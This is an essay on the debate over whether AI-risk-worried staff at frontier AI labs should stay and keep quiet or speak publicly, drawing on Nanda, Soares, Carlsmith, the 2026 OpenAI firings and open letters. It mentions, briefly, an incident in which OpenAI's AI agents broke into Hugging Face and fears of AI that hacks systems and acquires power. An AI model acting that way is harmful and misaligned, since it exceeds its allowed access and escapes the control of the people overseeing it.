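# The inside-game argument for staying quiet at frontier AI companies

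## What the argument claims

The inside-game argument is that people who fear advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity do more good by working at the companies that build it, and avoiding public alarm while they work there, than by warning the public. These frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable models. They are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and a few rivals. The inside game is the attempt to change such a company's decisions from within, through work, relationships and private argument. The outside game relies on public statements, the press, campaigns, law or independent evaluation. *The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay about government policy, similarly distinguishes open letters and press work from work inside ministries.

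This fear is common among the companies' safety staff. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that many former colleagues are "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". Benton says they feel stuck because they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described something closer to fatalism. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), quotes Coxon's remarks to *Time* about colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and decided to put their heads down and make their own work as safe as they could. Fatalism can lead people to stay even if they have no theory of how they could influence the company. The inside-game argument is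 an attempt to justify the same conduct as a strategy.

Much of the debate takes place on two websites: the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), and LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI risk. The argument seldom appears there in one piece. Parts of it come up in career advice, comment threads and footnotes, and assembled they run roughly like this:

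1. A worried person inside a frontier AI company has influence over what the company does that the same person would lack outside.
2. Public alarm from that person reduces the influence, because it costs access, trust and standing.
3. The lost influence is worth more than anything the public statement would achieve.
4. So the person should stay, and keep quiet.

The conclusion advises people to join a frontier AI company and to keep quiet once there, and these two pieces of advice need different support. Let O be the good someone would do outside the companies, Q the good they would do inside while keeping quiet, and V the good they would do inside while speaking openly, counting both the effect of the speech and any influence lost because of it. The case for joining requires Q or V to be larger than O, while the case for keeping quiet requires Q to be larger than V. Evidence that a lab is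 a good place to do safety work helps with the comparison to O but doesn't show whether Q is larger than V. The two decisions are linked if Q is larger than O but V is smaller than O, because the job is then worth taking only for someone willing and able to keep quiet.

### How quiet is quiet?

"Keeping quiet" can mean different amounts of restraint. An employee might simply decline to campaign against the employer by protesting outside the office, lobbying against bills the company supports, or giving interviews about its failings. Employers in any industry would hope for roughly this much restraint, and it leaves the employee free to tell anyone who asks that AI might kill everybody.

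Insiders who decline to endorse a halt to AI development withhold more. The obvious test case is the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, so some insiders have judged the consequences of signing bearable.

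The most extreme form of staying quiet is refusing to disclose one's own estimate of extinction risk, since outsiders then cannot learn even what the insider believes. The second premise looks weakest here. Benton notes that the chief executives of all three companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. An employee who puts a number on the danger goes only one step further than that, and far less far than someone who protests against the company. Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Other employees have also spoken publicly and stayed, whatever the consequences for them. When Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

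A reason to avoid campaigning is not necessarily a reason to avoid endorsing a halt, and neither is necessarily a reason to hide a probability estimate. Anyone who applies the inside-game argument to all three has to show that each would do more harm, by reducing the speaker's influence, than good.

### A case for joining that does not need silence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, before moving to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave (its "constitution" or "model spec"). His essay announcing the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is an unusually full public account of why someone with these fears would take such a job.

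Some of Carlsmith's reasons are about the role. He thinks that a badly written spec could lead to catastrophe even if the model obeys it, that the spec's content will interact with efforts to make models obey at all, and that it matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thinks his background suits the work, and he wants direct contact with a process he had been writing about from a distance. He concedes that most of the risk may come from AIs that disobey their spec, in which case improving the text would not address the main problem.

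Other reasons concern the company. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, because a frontier lab can do some things better than others can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, setting industry norms and backing suitable regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't treat the question as decisive, since he thinks a safety researcher can do good at a harmful company if their own work pushes in the right direction. But he cautions in a footnote that we should by default expect an employee to push the institution further in the direction it is already heading, so an exception needs a specific reason.

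Carlsmith's reservations are severe. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks there is a real possibility that Anthropic itself would cause the disaster or contribute heavily to it. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them try. He supports global restraint on AI capabilities. He can imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for having impact that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

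Carlsmith published all of this as he was joining Anthropic. Under terms he negotiated before starting, Anthropic must approve public writing about his work there, but he may otherwise write freely, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects friction and informal pressure, and says that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wants would be a strong reason to leave. His case for joining therefore relies on being able to speak, which is nearly the opposite of the inside-game conclusion. However, he does not accept a duty to object every time he disagrees with the company.

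Two details are closer to the case for staying quiet. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that Anthropic should spend its "crying danger" points wisely, since its position in the industry makes its technical warnings unusually credible. This claim is about the company's credibility, and applying it to what an employee should say under their own name would take a further argument. Carlsmith had also not signed the Statement on Superintelligence when a reader asked about it. The reason he gave was a hesitation over the clause about public support, not a wish to protect his influence. He said he wanted to think it through and might still sign.

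### What a position inside is worth

The first premise combines several benefits, and critics who advise against any job at a frontier lab dispute each of them. They argue that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, while nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe. They think adding a talented person to that effort is harmful unless something very strong outweighs the harm.

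Information is the benefit that comes closest to being quantified. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to a well-connected outside researcher as an employee's access. Their median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view among the company staff Buck asked. The outsider they have in mind reads everything published, hears the rumours and talks to lab staff all the time. They think a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between that outsider and the company's chief executive, but not all of it, because companies compartmentalise and an employee still has to wait for news of what competitors are doing.

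Outsiders still learn a great deal, and sooner than they used to. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for ten months, but competition has since pushed companies to release faster. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Buck and Anders rate secret algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind and reveal much about how training works. The main things outsiders don't learn are how companies train their models to be safe in practice and how the people in charge react to evidence that a model is misaligned.

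This is an informed guess, offered without much confidence. A reader with fewer friends at the labs would gain more by joining. The gap could also widen a lot if one company pulled ahead by using its own AI for research and no longer felt pressure to release anything. But the figure is modest for now, partly because insiders talk. The safety researchers Buck knows mostly tell him things their employers would approve of. That supports having people inside and, if anything, counts against their staying quiet.

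Influence on technical practice has better support. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board, points out that lab staff get stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people who will use their results. It also says that Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to a model's capabilities seems to have prompted similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics answer that work which makes a model easier to control also makes it easier to sell. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. It began as an alignment technique and became a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the field, but still guesses that much alignment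 research lowers risk on balance. Bengio grants that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public, but urges them to leave because he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough. Critics add that anyone good enough to be hired by a lab could already do strong research elsewhere, and that a contract may stop them from taking their discoveries with them.

The argument also claims that if a worried person turns the job down, someone less worried will take it. The critics reply that this justifies taking the job only if the worried person adds nothing to capabilities, adds something to safety and has no better option outside. They think the last condition fails because policy work is urgent and short of people. 80,000 Hours is also sceptical, because a company that makes an offer presumably expects better work from that candidate than from the next one on the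 list, and if the work is harmful, doing it better could increase the harm.

Even sympathetic advisers put the least weight on the benefit that silence is supposed to protect, a voice in high-stakes decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. The guide does tell employees to pick their battles because some objections could hurt their chances of advancement, which is a mild form of the argument's second premise. Critics go further and say that to steer a lab, a newcomer would have to reach a position of influence, avoid capture (being changed by the employer's incentives and culture), push the organisation against its commercial interests and survive the backlash. They cite the safety-focused staff who left OpenAI as evidence of how such attempts tend to end. A later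 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, is more hopeful about what employees can do, but its example doesn't favour staying quiet, since current OpenAI staff won clarifications and commitments after raising concerns about the company's political activities both publicly and privately.

The last benefit is being able to blow the whistle. If labs keep their most powerful models to themselves, an employee may be the only person able to warn that something has gone badly wrong. The critics have three replies. Companies will reserve the most sensitive information for senior people, some of whom already say privately that they would speak up, so a new recruit adds little. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because the company can move them off sensitive work even if the law protects them from dismissal. And there may never be a single clear moment to act, since evidence that convinces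 an expert may not seem conclusive to a politician.

The point about seniority is in tension with Redwood's estimate of how much an ordinary technical employee can already see, although Redwood also expects the leading company to become more opaque as the stakes rise. The other two replies are a bigger problem together than separately, because an employee who follows both can stay quiet for an entire career without ever deciding to. If a warning can be used only once, it makes sense to save it for the decisive moment, and if the danger builds up gradually, there will always be a reason to wait for better evidence.

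## Whether silence protects influence inside the company

The inside-game argument assumes that employees who raise alarm publicly lose influence inside the company. In September 2025 Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave an unusually explicit account of how this happens. Critics of the inside game had asked worried lab employees to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to the current race. Nanda declined. He wouldn't campaign for a ban anyway, because he thinks it is politically unachievable and governments would probably implement it badly. But he said that speaking out would probably be a mistake even for someone who agreed with the statement.

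He argued that either nobody notices such a statement and it achieves nothing, or people do notice, including colleagues who are annoyed that it might cause trouble for the lab. He doesn't expect companies to fire people over this, since that would risk creating a martyr. He thinks OpenAI came out badly from firing Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two researchers dismissed for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). He worries that senior figures will come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and be harder to persuade when a decision matters. He assumes this has already happened to some extent, because executives elsewhere watched several waves of safety staff leave OpenAI.

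An employee who embarrasses the company in an interview may also lose permission to give more. Nanda guesses that large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to produce a damaging headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and its hosts usually agree because they want to interview other people from the same lab. Nanda thinks a researcher could perhaps lose their job for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things. For anything milder, he expects a warning or a loss of permission.

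He thinks people who want to change the culture of a lab should argue loudly inside it instead. They could circulate a memo, post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular internal channels, and state their real views where the whole company can read them. He expects this to be very hard, and it isn't one of his top priorities. One Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, reports regularly telling colleagues that the world's approach to AI is reckless. The employee says this has had few social consequences, but wouldn't assume the same is true at other labs.

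### What a strict press policy reveals

Nanda argues that large companies are not coherent, so one that won't let its researchers say the race is dangerous may still listen to them about other things. The people who handle interview requests are responsible for protecting the company's image and aren't expected to judge whether a warning is important for the world. More senior people could overrule them but are extremely busy. A safety researcher mostly needs to persuade other people: the engineers who decide how to train models, the security staff, those who set the company's policy positions, and the executives who make the largest decisions. A strict press office is therefore only weak evidence about how these people will behave.

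Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the race, accepts much of this. He asks only that researchers who give interviews about their technical work mention in passing that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, if they believe that. He thinks Google might well respond with a warning out of bureaucratic habit, because nobody there has considered how this remark differs from a complaint about the climate impact of data centres. He says the researcher should then press the issue. If the company backs down, everyone else can speak more easily. If senior people consider the matter and still refuse, the researcher has learned that the company is safety-washing, or using its safety staff to look more responsible than it is. Soares thinks that working there would then probably be worse than the researcher's next-best option.

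This is a good answer to the point about incoherence, because it forces people with the authority to make a decision to make one. But it depends on the researcher being important enough for anyone senior to get involved, and being prepared to leave. Soares says that for researchers with a low profile, earnestly trying to change the internal culture is probably even better than making a public statement. He and Nanda are closer on junior staff than their argument about podcasts suggests.

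### When does speaking pay?

The disagreement can be put into a rough model. Speaking is worthwhile if

*chance outsiders notice × public benefit > chance colleagues notice × influence lost*

where the benefit and the loss are in the same units. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance of noticing a statement and colleagues a 20% chance (these numbers are invented). The public benefit then has to be more than ten times the influence lost. If the two chances are equal, they cancel, and the benefit only has to be larger than the loss. This holds whether both are 2% or both are 50%. The fact that hardly anyone will notice a statement is therefore no reason to stay silent, because it reduces the expected cost as much as the expected benefit. Obscurity favours silence only when colleagues are more likely to notice than outsiders.

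Colleagues have some reasons to be more attentive, since they know the speaker and may follow the same accounts. But Nanda says that most safety staff have no public profile and that their colleagues on capabilities teams don't keep track of who has said what. His advice about internal memos also makes a ratio like ten to one hard to defend. He considers a memo to the whole company safer than a post on social media, even though the memo is far more likely to reach colleagues. So on his account, employees lose influence mainly through bad publicity, which requires outsiders to notice, and not just because colleagues learn what they believe. The two chances are then probably similar, and Nanda's conclusion has to rest on the public benefit being small compared with the influence lost. He believes it is small because he doubts that a few more names from the labs would matter when scientists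 as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton are already warning of the danger.

The model leaves out the part of the loss that falls on other people. If executives start to distrust safety researchers as a group, a single outspoken employee can reduce the influence of colleagues who never agreed to take the risk. This is the best reason for restraint in Nanda's account. The model also leaves out the possibility that the loss is negative, meaning that speaking out increases influence. Soares thinks that even a dozen respected people speaking out at one lab would widen the range of views their colleagues felt able to express.

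People may also overestimate what they would lose by speaking publicly. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind, who once shared Nanda's view, recalls a vague and often baseless fear of doing so at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. Even during a period when they hardly cared about staying at OpenAI, they were scared of angering people enough to be fired. They now think this fear arises because few people in a company act on their own view of what is bad for its reputation, and almost everyone watches what others treat as risky. If so, employees who stay quiet to protect their influence help maintain the taboo. The former employee suggests looking for things to say that would make the company's leaders look clearly unjust if they fired someone for saying them.

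The same person cited Washington as a precedent, claiming that years of quiet influence there mattered little once ChatGPT changed what people could say about AI. This example is weaker, as someone pointed out in reply. ChatGPT publicly demonstrated what AI could do, so the episode shows that evidence can change minds but shows little about the effect of brave individuals. The testimony about fear is more useful, though it is one person's memory, and even a vague fear can be correct.

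### Outspoken researchers at OpenAI

The second premise got a rough test in 2026, when a number of researchers began to speak openly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported for Axios that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other labs while publicly criticising company strategy. These researchers have leverage because they are scarce. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

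The company's policies moved in the direction these researchers wanted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped push the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Curi gives a third explanation, that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after a series of safety incidents. They had reason to try to shape regulation because it was starting to look inevitable.

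It's hard to separate these causes. Still, if the strong form of the second premise were true, people who criticise their employer in public would lose their say in what it does, and these researchers apparently didn't. The Anthropic staff who publicly backed Jacob Coxon's resignation statement in September are a similar case. The researchers' criticism may have hurt OpenAI's standing in Washington, though. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

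On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been outspoken. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), Balesni had posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had warned about the danger of racing towards self-improving AI.

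OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

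The three dispute this. Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. He says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denies sharing any company secrets and calls the stated reason a pretext.

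Wang's case is different. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. They say she reported this to the executive within minutes. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

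This evidence neither establishes retaliation nor rules it out. The timing fits a punishment for public criticism, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter calling for slower development, so public dissent alone doesn't explain why the company dismissed these three. By their own accounts, the reasons they were given concerned private contact with outsiders and access to an inbox. If those reasons were genuine, the case provides little evidence about the risk of speaking publicly. It does suggest that quiet cooperation with outside experts, though it seems more discreet, can be riskier than speaking publicly when the rules are unclear. Korbak and colleagues say that company policies on the investigation were still being written while it was under way.

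The effect on those who remain may not depend on which side is right. According to the letter, if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. The vague fear described earlier could spread this way, this time with a concrete basis.

### Does this carry over to junior staff?

The researchers in the Axios report could speak because losing them would hurt their employers. A junior employee doesn't have that protection, and a manager who finds them tiresome can give the interesting work to someone else without anyone outside the company hearing about it. The public record is misleading because it includes the famous researchers who spoke and kept their influence, and the few people whose dismissals became news, but hardly anyone whom a company quietly passed over.

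A junior employee also has less influence to lose, since executives weren't asking for their opinion. They could still lose their job, their training and any influence they might have had in ten years. That future influence is a reason to stay quiet, but a weaker one given the chance that they never reach a senior position and the chance that AI develops too quickly for influence in ten years to matter. The possible benefit of speaking out is smaller too, because journalists and politicians pay less attention to a name they don't recognise. If the employee joins a statement that hundreds of colleagues have signed, outsiders are more likely to notice it and managers will find it harder to single anyone out.

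The 2026 evidence gives senior researchers good reason to doubt that they need to stay quiet. For junior staff, the need for silence depends much more on the company and on how they speak. It is safer for them to post an estimate of extinction risk, as senior colleagues have already done, than to criticise a product launch on their own.

### Capture

Silence might preserve someone's influence and still fail if, by the time they can use it, they no longer want what they came for. The critics Nanda was replying to describe this problem, known as capture, as gradual. Someone joins a lab with an ambitious plan to make it safer. The job then narrows their options little by little, and at each point carrying on as usual is the sensible choice. Eventually the plan shrinks to staying because a worse person would take their place, and doing whatever small good is still possible. Finally, their beliefs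 or values shift to justify what they have already done. Some people keep their original beliefs but stop acting on them, except among friends who share them.

Most of this is an argument against joining, since workplace pressure affects outspoken employees too. The critics think silence makes it worse. They don't explain how, but one plausible reason is that someone who has publicly said the race should stop has left a record that friends, colleagues and they themselves can compare with their later conduct. A quiet employee can revise a private plan without anyone else noticing, and perhaps without noticing it themselves. Capture lowers both Q (the value of working inside quietly) and V (the value of working inside openly), but it probably lowers Q more. The critics suggest that before accepting a job, people ask themselves how surprised they would be to end up either leaving with regret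 or just getting along, and that they ask people whose judgement they trust to argue against the plan.

Bengio describes something similar in his own past. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says he couldn't sustain it after ChatGPT. He says he isn't judging those who stay at the labs, and grants that they have real reasons to. His testimony is honest but a little awkward for the critics, because he blames love of the work rather than pressure from an employer. If love of the work can distort someone's judgement, leaving a lab for another AI project may not help. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to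 build safer AI.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is a closer match. Zarkesh, who had risen to lead a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, wrote it about three months after leaving. The letter describes how good intentions can produce the problem. If you believe your company is more responsible than its rivals, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises that do so become easier to justify. You also have a reason to think badly of the rivals, because the better they look, the weaker the case for your own work. Zarkesh says Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without accelerating it, to regarding progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

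Zarkesh had doubts while at the company, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Working among intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases made those biases hard to see. This is a problem for anyone who plans to stay quiet and trusts themselves to notice when things have gone too far. But this is one person's recollection, and it comes after hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who presumably have their own biases. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for letting in external evaluators and delaying the training of its next model, so the letter doesn't show that the company has stopped responding to safety concerns.

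Outsiders can easily mistake disagreement for capture. Nanda asked his critics to consider this before concluding that his job had corrupted him. He doubts that a ban would work, and he doesn't believe alignment is so hard that every other plan is doomed. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion opposed a pause but wanted colleagues to feel free to demand one. Even a change of mind after joining a lab proves little, since employees see evidence that outsiders don't. There is more reason to suspect capture when someone's views keep shifting in their employer's favor and they can't say what would make them leave. When he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith publicly named one thing that would make him leave, so outsiders can hold him to it.

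## What silence tells the public

An employee who keeps quiet may preserve some influence at work, but the silence can mislead people outside the company. Soares pressed this point on Nanda in September 2025. He said that most policymakers who follow AI are unsure whether the race to superintelligence and its dangers are real, and that they look to the companies for a signal. If everyone at the companies assumes the race will go on regardless, and so nobody says the world would be better off without it, politicians have one less reason to end it, which makes the race more likely to continue.

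Lab leaders talk about risk, but Soares sees a big difference between saying that AI is dangerous and asking governments to shut down every AI company, including one's own. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who builds it only because rivals would do so anyway, ought to welcome a general shutdown. Outsiders notice when that person doesn't ask for one. Soares says he has heard this reaction from several elected officials, though he gives no details.

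Nanda accepts part of this. He thinks audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is holding something back, as they would in most industries. He concedes that some viewers of his own podcast interviews will draw the wrong conclusions, which he considers a real drawback but an acceptable one. One problem is that listeners who follow his rule won't know which way to correct. If a safety researcher sounds calm, a suspicious listener could decide that the researcher is privately terrified, or that even the researcher's mild warnings are exaggerated to promote the product.

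A related worry is safety-washing, since even excellent safety research can make a company look more responsible than it is. Soares thinks the companies' main excuse for continuing is that they are working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), so the presence of respected alignment researchers lends credibility to the race. If they all resigned and blamed the race, he thinks policymakers would be much more likely to take notice. Nanda doubts that losing their work would hurt the companies' image much, although he thinks a mass public resignation could matter as whistleblowing. Much of the ordinary work of training a model is getting it to do what people want, and a company could present the engineers who do this to politicians as its alignment team. If he is right, one researcher's presence lends a company little credibility, but politicians also can't learn much from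 the existence of a safety team, and what its members say matters more.

### Three norms for worried employees

Soares and Nanda were arguing about a LessWrong post by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, the critics who wanted lab employees to speak up if they feared extinction and would prefer a ban on dangerous AI. The post proposed three norms:

1. These employees should say publicly that a saner world would agree not to build such systems, at least until somebody knows how to do it safely.
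2. Those with influence should press their lab to let staff say this without retaliation. If the lab won't, they should say so publicly.
3. Others who share the fear should praise people who join a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join and stay silent.

Speaking out can be as simple as a blog post, a comment, a remark on a podcast or support for somebody else's statement. Colleagues need only be able to tell that the employee would prefer a ban. Bagiński and Buteau are also happy for people to limit what they risk by speaking out. An employee could promise to help the company win until the outside world stops everyone, while publicly asking the outside world to do so. They compare this to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States kept building warheads while signalling that it wanted both sides to have fewer.

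The case for distrusting silent employees is that nobody can tell what their motives are. Someone who hopes to make a lab safer from within behaves much like someone who wants an interesting, well-paid job and has learned how to reassure worried friends. A public statement that involves some personal sacrifice helps to distinguish the two.

One reader objected that this was a threat by proxy, since it recruits a whole community to withhold respect from people who don't comply. One of the pair replied that nobody is owed respect, and that withholding it is no more a threat than giving dirty looks to someone who takes all the pizza at a conference. He said he mainly wanted respect to go to people who deserved it. This is a fair defence of privately thinking less of someone, but a weaker defence of a published norm, because announcing a penalty in advance gives people a reason to comply, whatever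 the intent.

Still, many reasonable norms put pressure on people, so calling this one a threat is only a weak objection. A bigger problem is that the norm relies on statements being informative and could make them less so. A statement is informative partly because the speaker loses something at work by making it. If it also wins approval from friends, people who don't believe it have a reason to make it. Another participant predicted this kind of peer pressure towards extreme statements. The norm could also punish people who honestly disagree. Bagiński and Buteau ask only people who prefer a ban to say so, but an outsider can't tell whether a silent employee prefers one.

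### Why each person waits

Bagiński and Buteau describe the problem as a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so both may settle for rabbits. Here the stag is an international agreement to stop the race, and the rabbit is whatever small improvement someone can make inside a lab.

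Speaking out can have the same structure. Suppose a lone speaker does 1 unit of good and loses influence worth 5. If eleven colleagues speak too, the twelfth voice adds 10 units, because outsiders can no longer dismiss the group as eccentrics, and costs only 2, because managers find it harder to single anyone out. (These numbers are invented.) Compared with staying silent, speaking alone is worth −4 and speaking with the others is worth +8. If *p* is the chance that the other eleven will speak, then speaking is worthwhile when

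*8p − 4(1 − p) > 0*, which means *p > 1/3*.

All twelve might want the race to stop but still put *p* below a third and wait. Telling each of them in confidence that the others agree may not be enough, because they also have to expect the others to act, and the others are making the same calculation. They lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A public letter can create it. An organiser could collect signatures privately and publish them only after twelve people had signed, so that nobody risked speaking alone.

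The example works only if the twelfth voice adds more than the first. If later voices added little, people would have a reason to leave speaking out to others. Nanda has a more basic doubt that extra names would matter. He said that even if half of all safety staff at the labs began calling for a shutdown, many of the others would sincerely disagree, and outsiders would see the same mess of conflicting opinions as before.

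Soares hoped that his dozen respected people inside one lab would eventually make it easier for the lab's leaders to speak out too. Nanda said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for all the labs to be shut down, and Soares agreed that 50 might be hard. These estimates are compatible, because Soares was guessing how many people it would take to change a lab's culture and Nanda was guessing how many would volunteer. They disagreed more about whether a change of that size would influence governments.

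### What 1,300 employees asked for

Ten months later, far more than 50 employees signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from staff at frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Nolan reported that it had more than 1,300 by September.

The signatories warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control it. They said society may need the option to gain time, but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international project to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would include technical methods and forms of governance.

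The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but signing it doesn't commit anyone to using it. Someone who wanted the race to continue at full speed for another year could sign in good conscience. News reports sometimes made the letter sound stronger. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, described it as urging the government to slow AI down. Some signatories did want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment calling the race deadly and saying that survival depends on coordinating to slow it.

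So the letter doesn't refute Nanda's forecast, which was about calls for a shutdown. It is also a weak test of courage, because employees take little risk by agreeing with their bosses, and the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter did create common knowledge of support for a weaker claim, which is one reason John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave for signing. Anyone at these companies who now says that AI progress could outrun human control can point to more than a thousand colleagues who have said so too. But the letter doesn't show how many of them would have signed something stronger, or whether fear or disagreement would have stopped the rest.

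### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He expected there would soon be superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

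He said that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to him, many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press to sound sensible, then express fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but felt locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

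Coxon objected to the fatalism this produces. He asked lab researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was fairly hopeful about the second option. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more likely, though preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

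The charge of irresponsibility is broader than an accusation of specific wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, and that what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. An employee who does good safety work can therefore agree with most of what he said.

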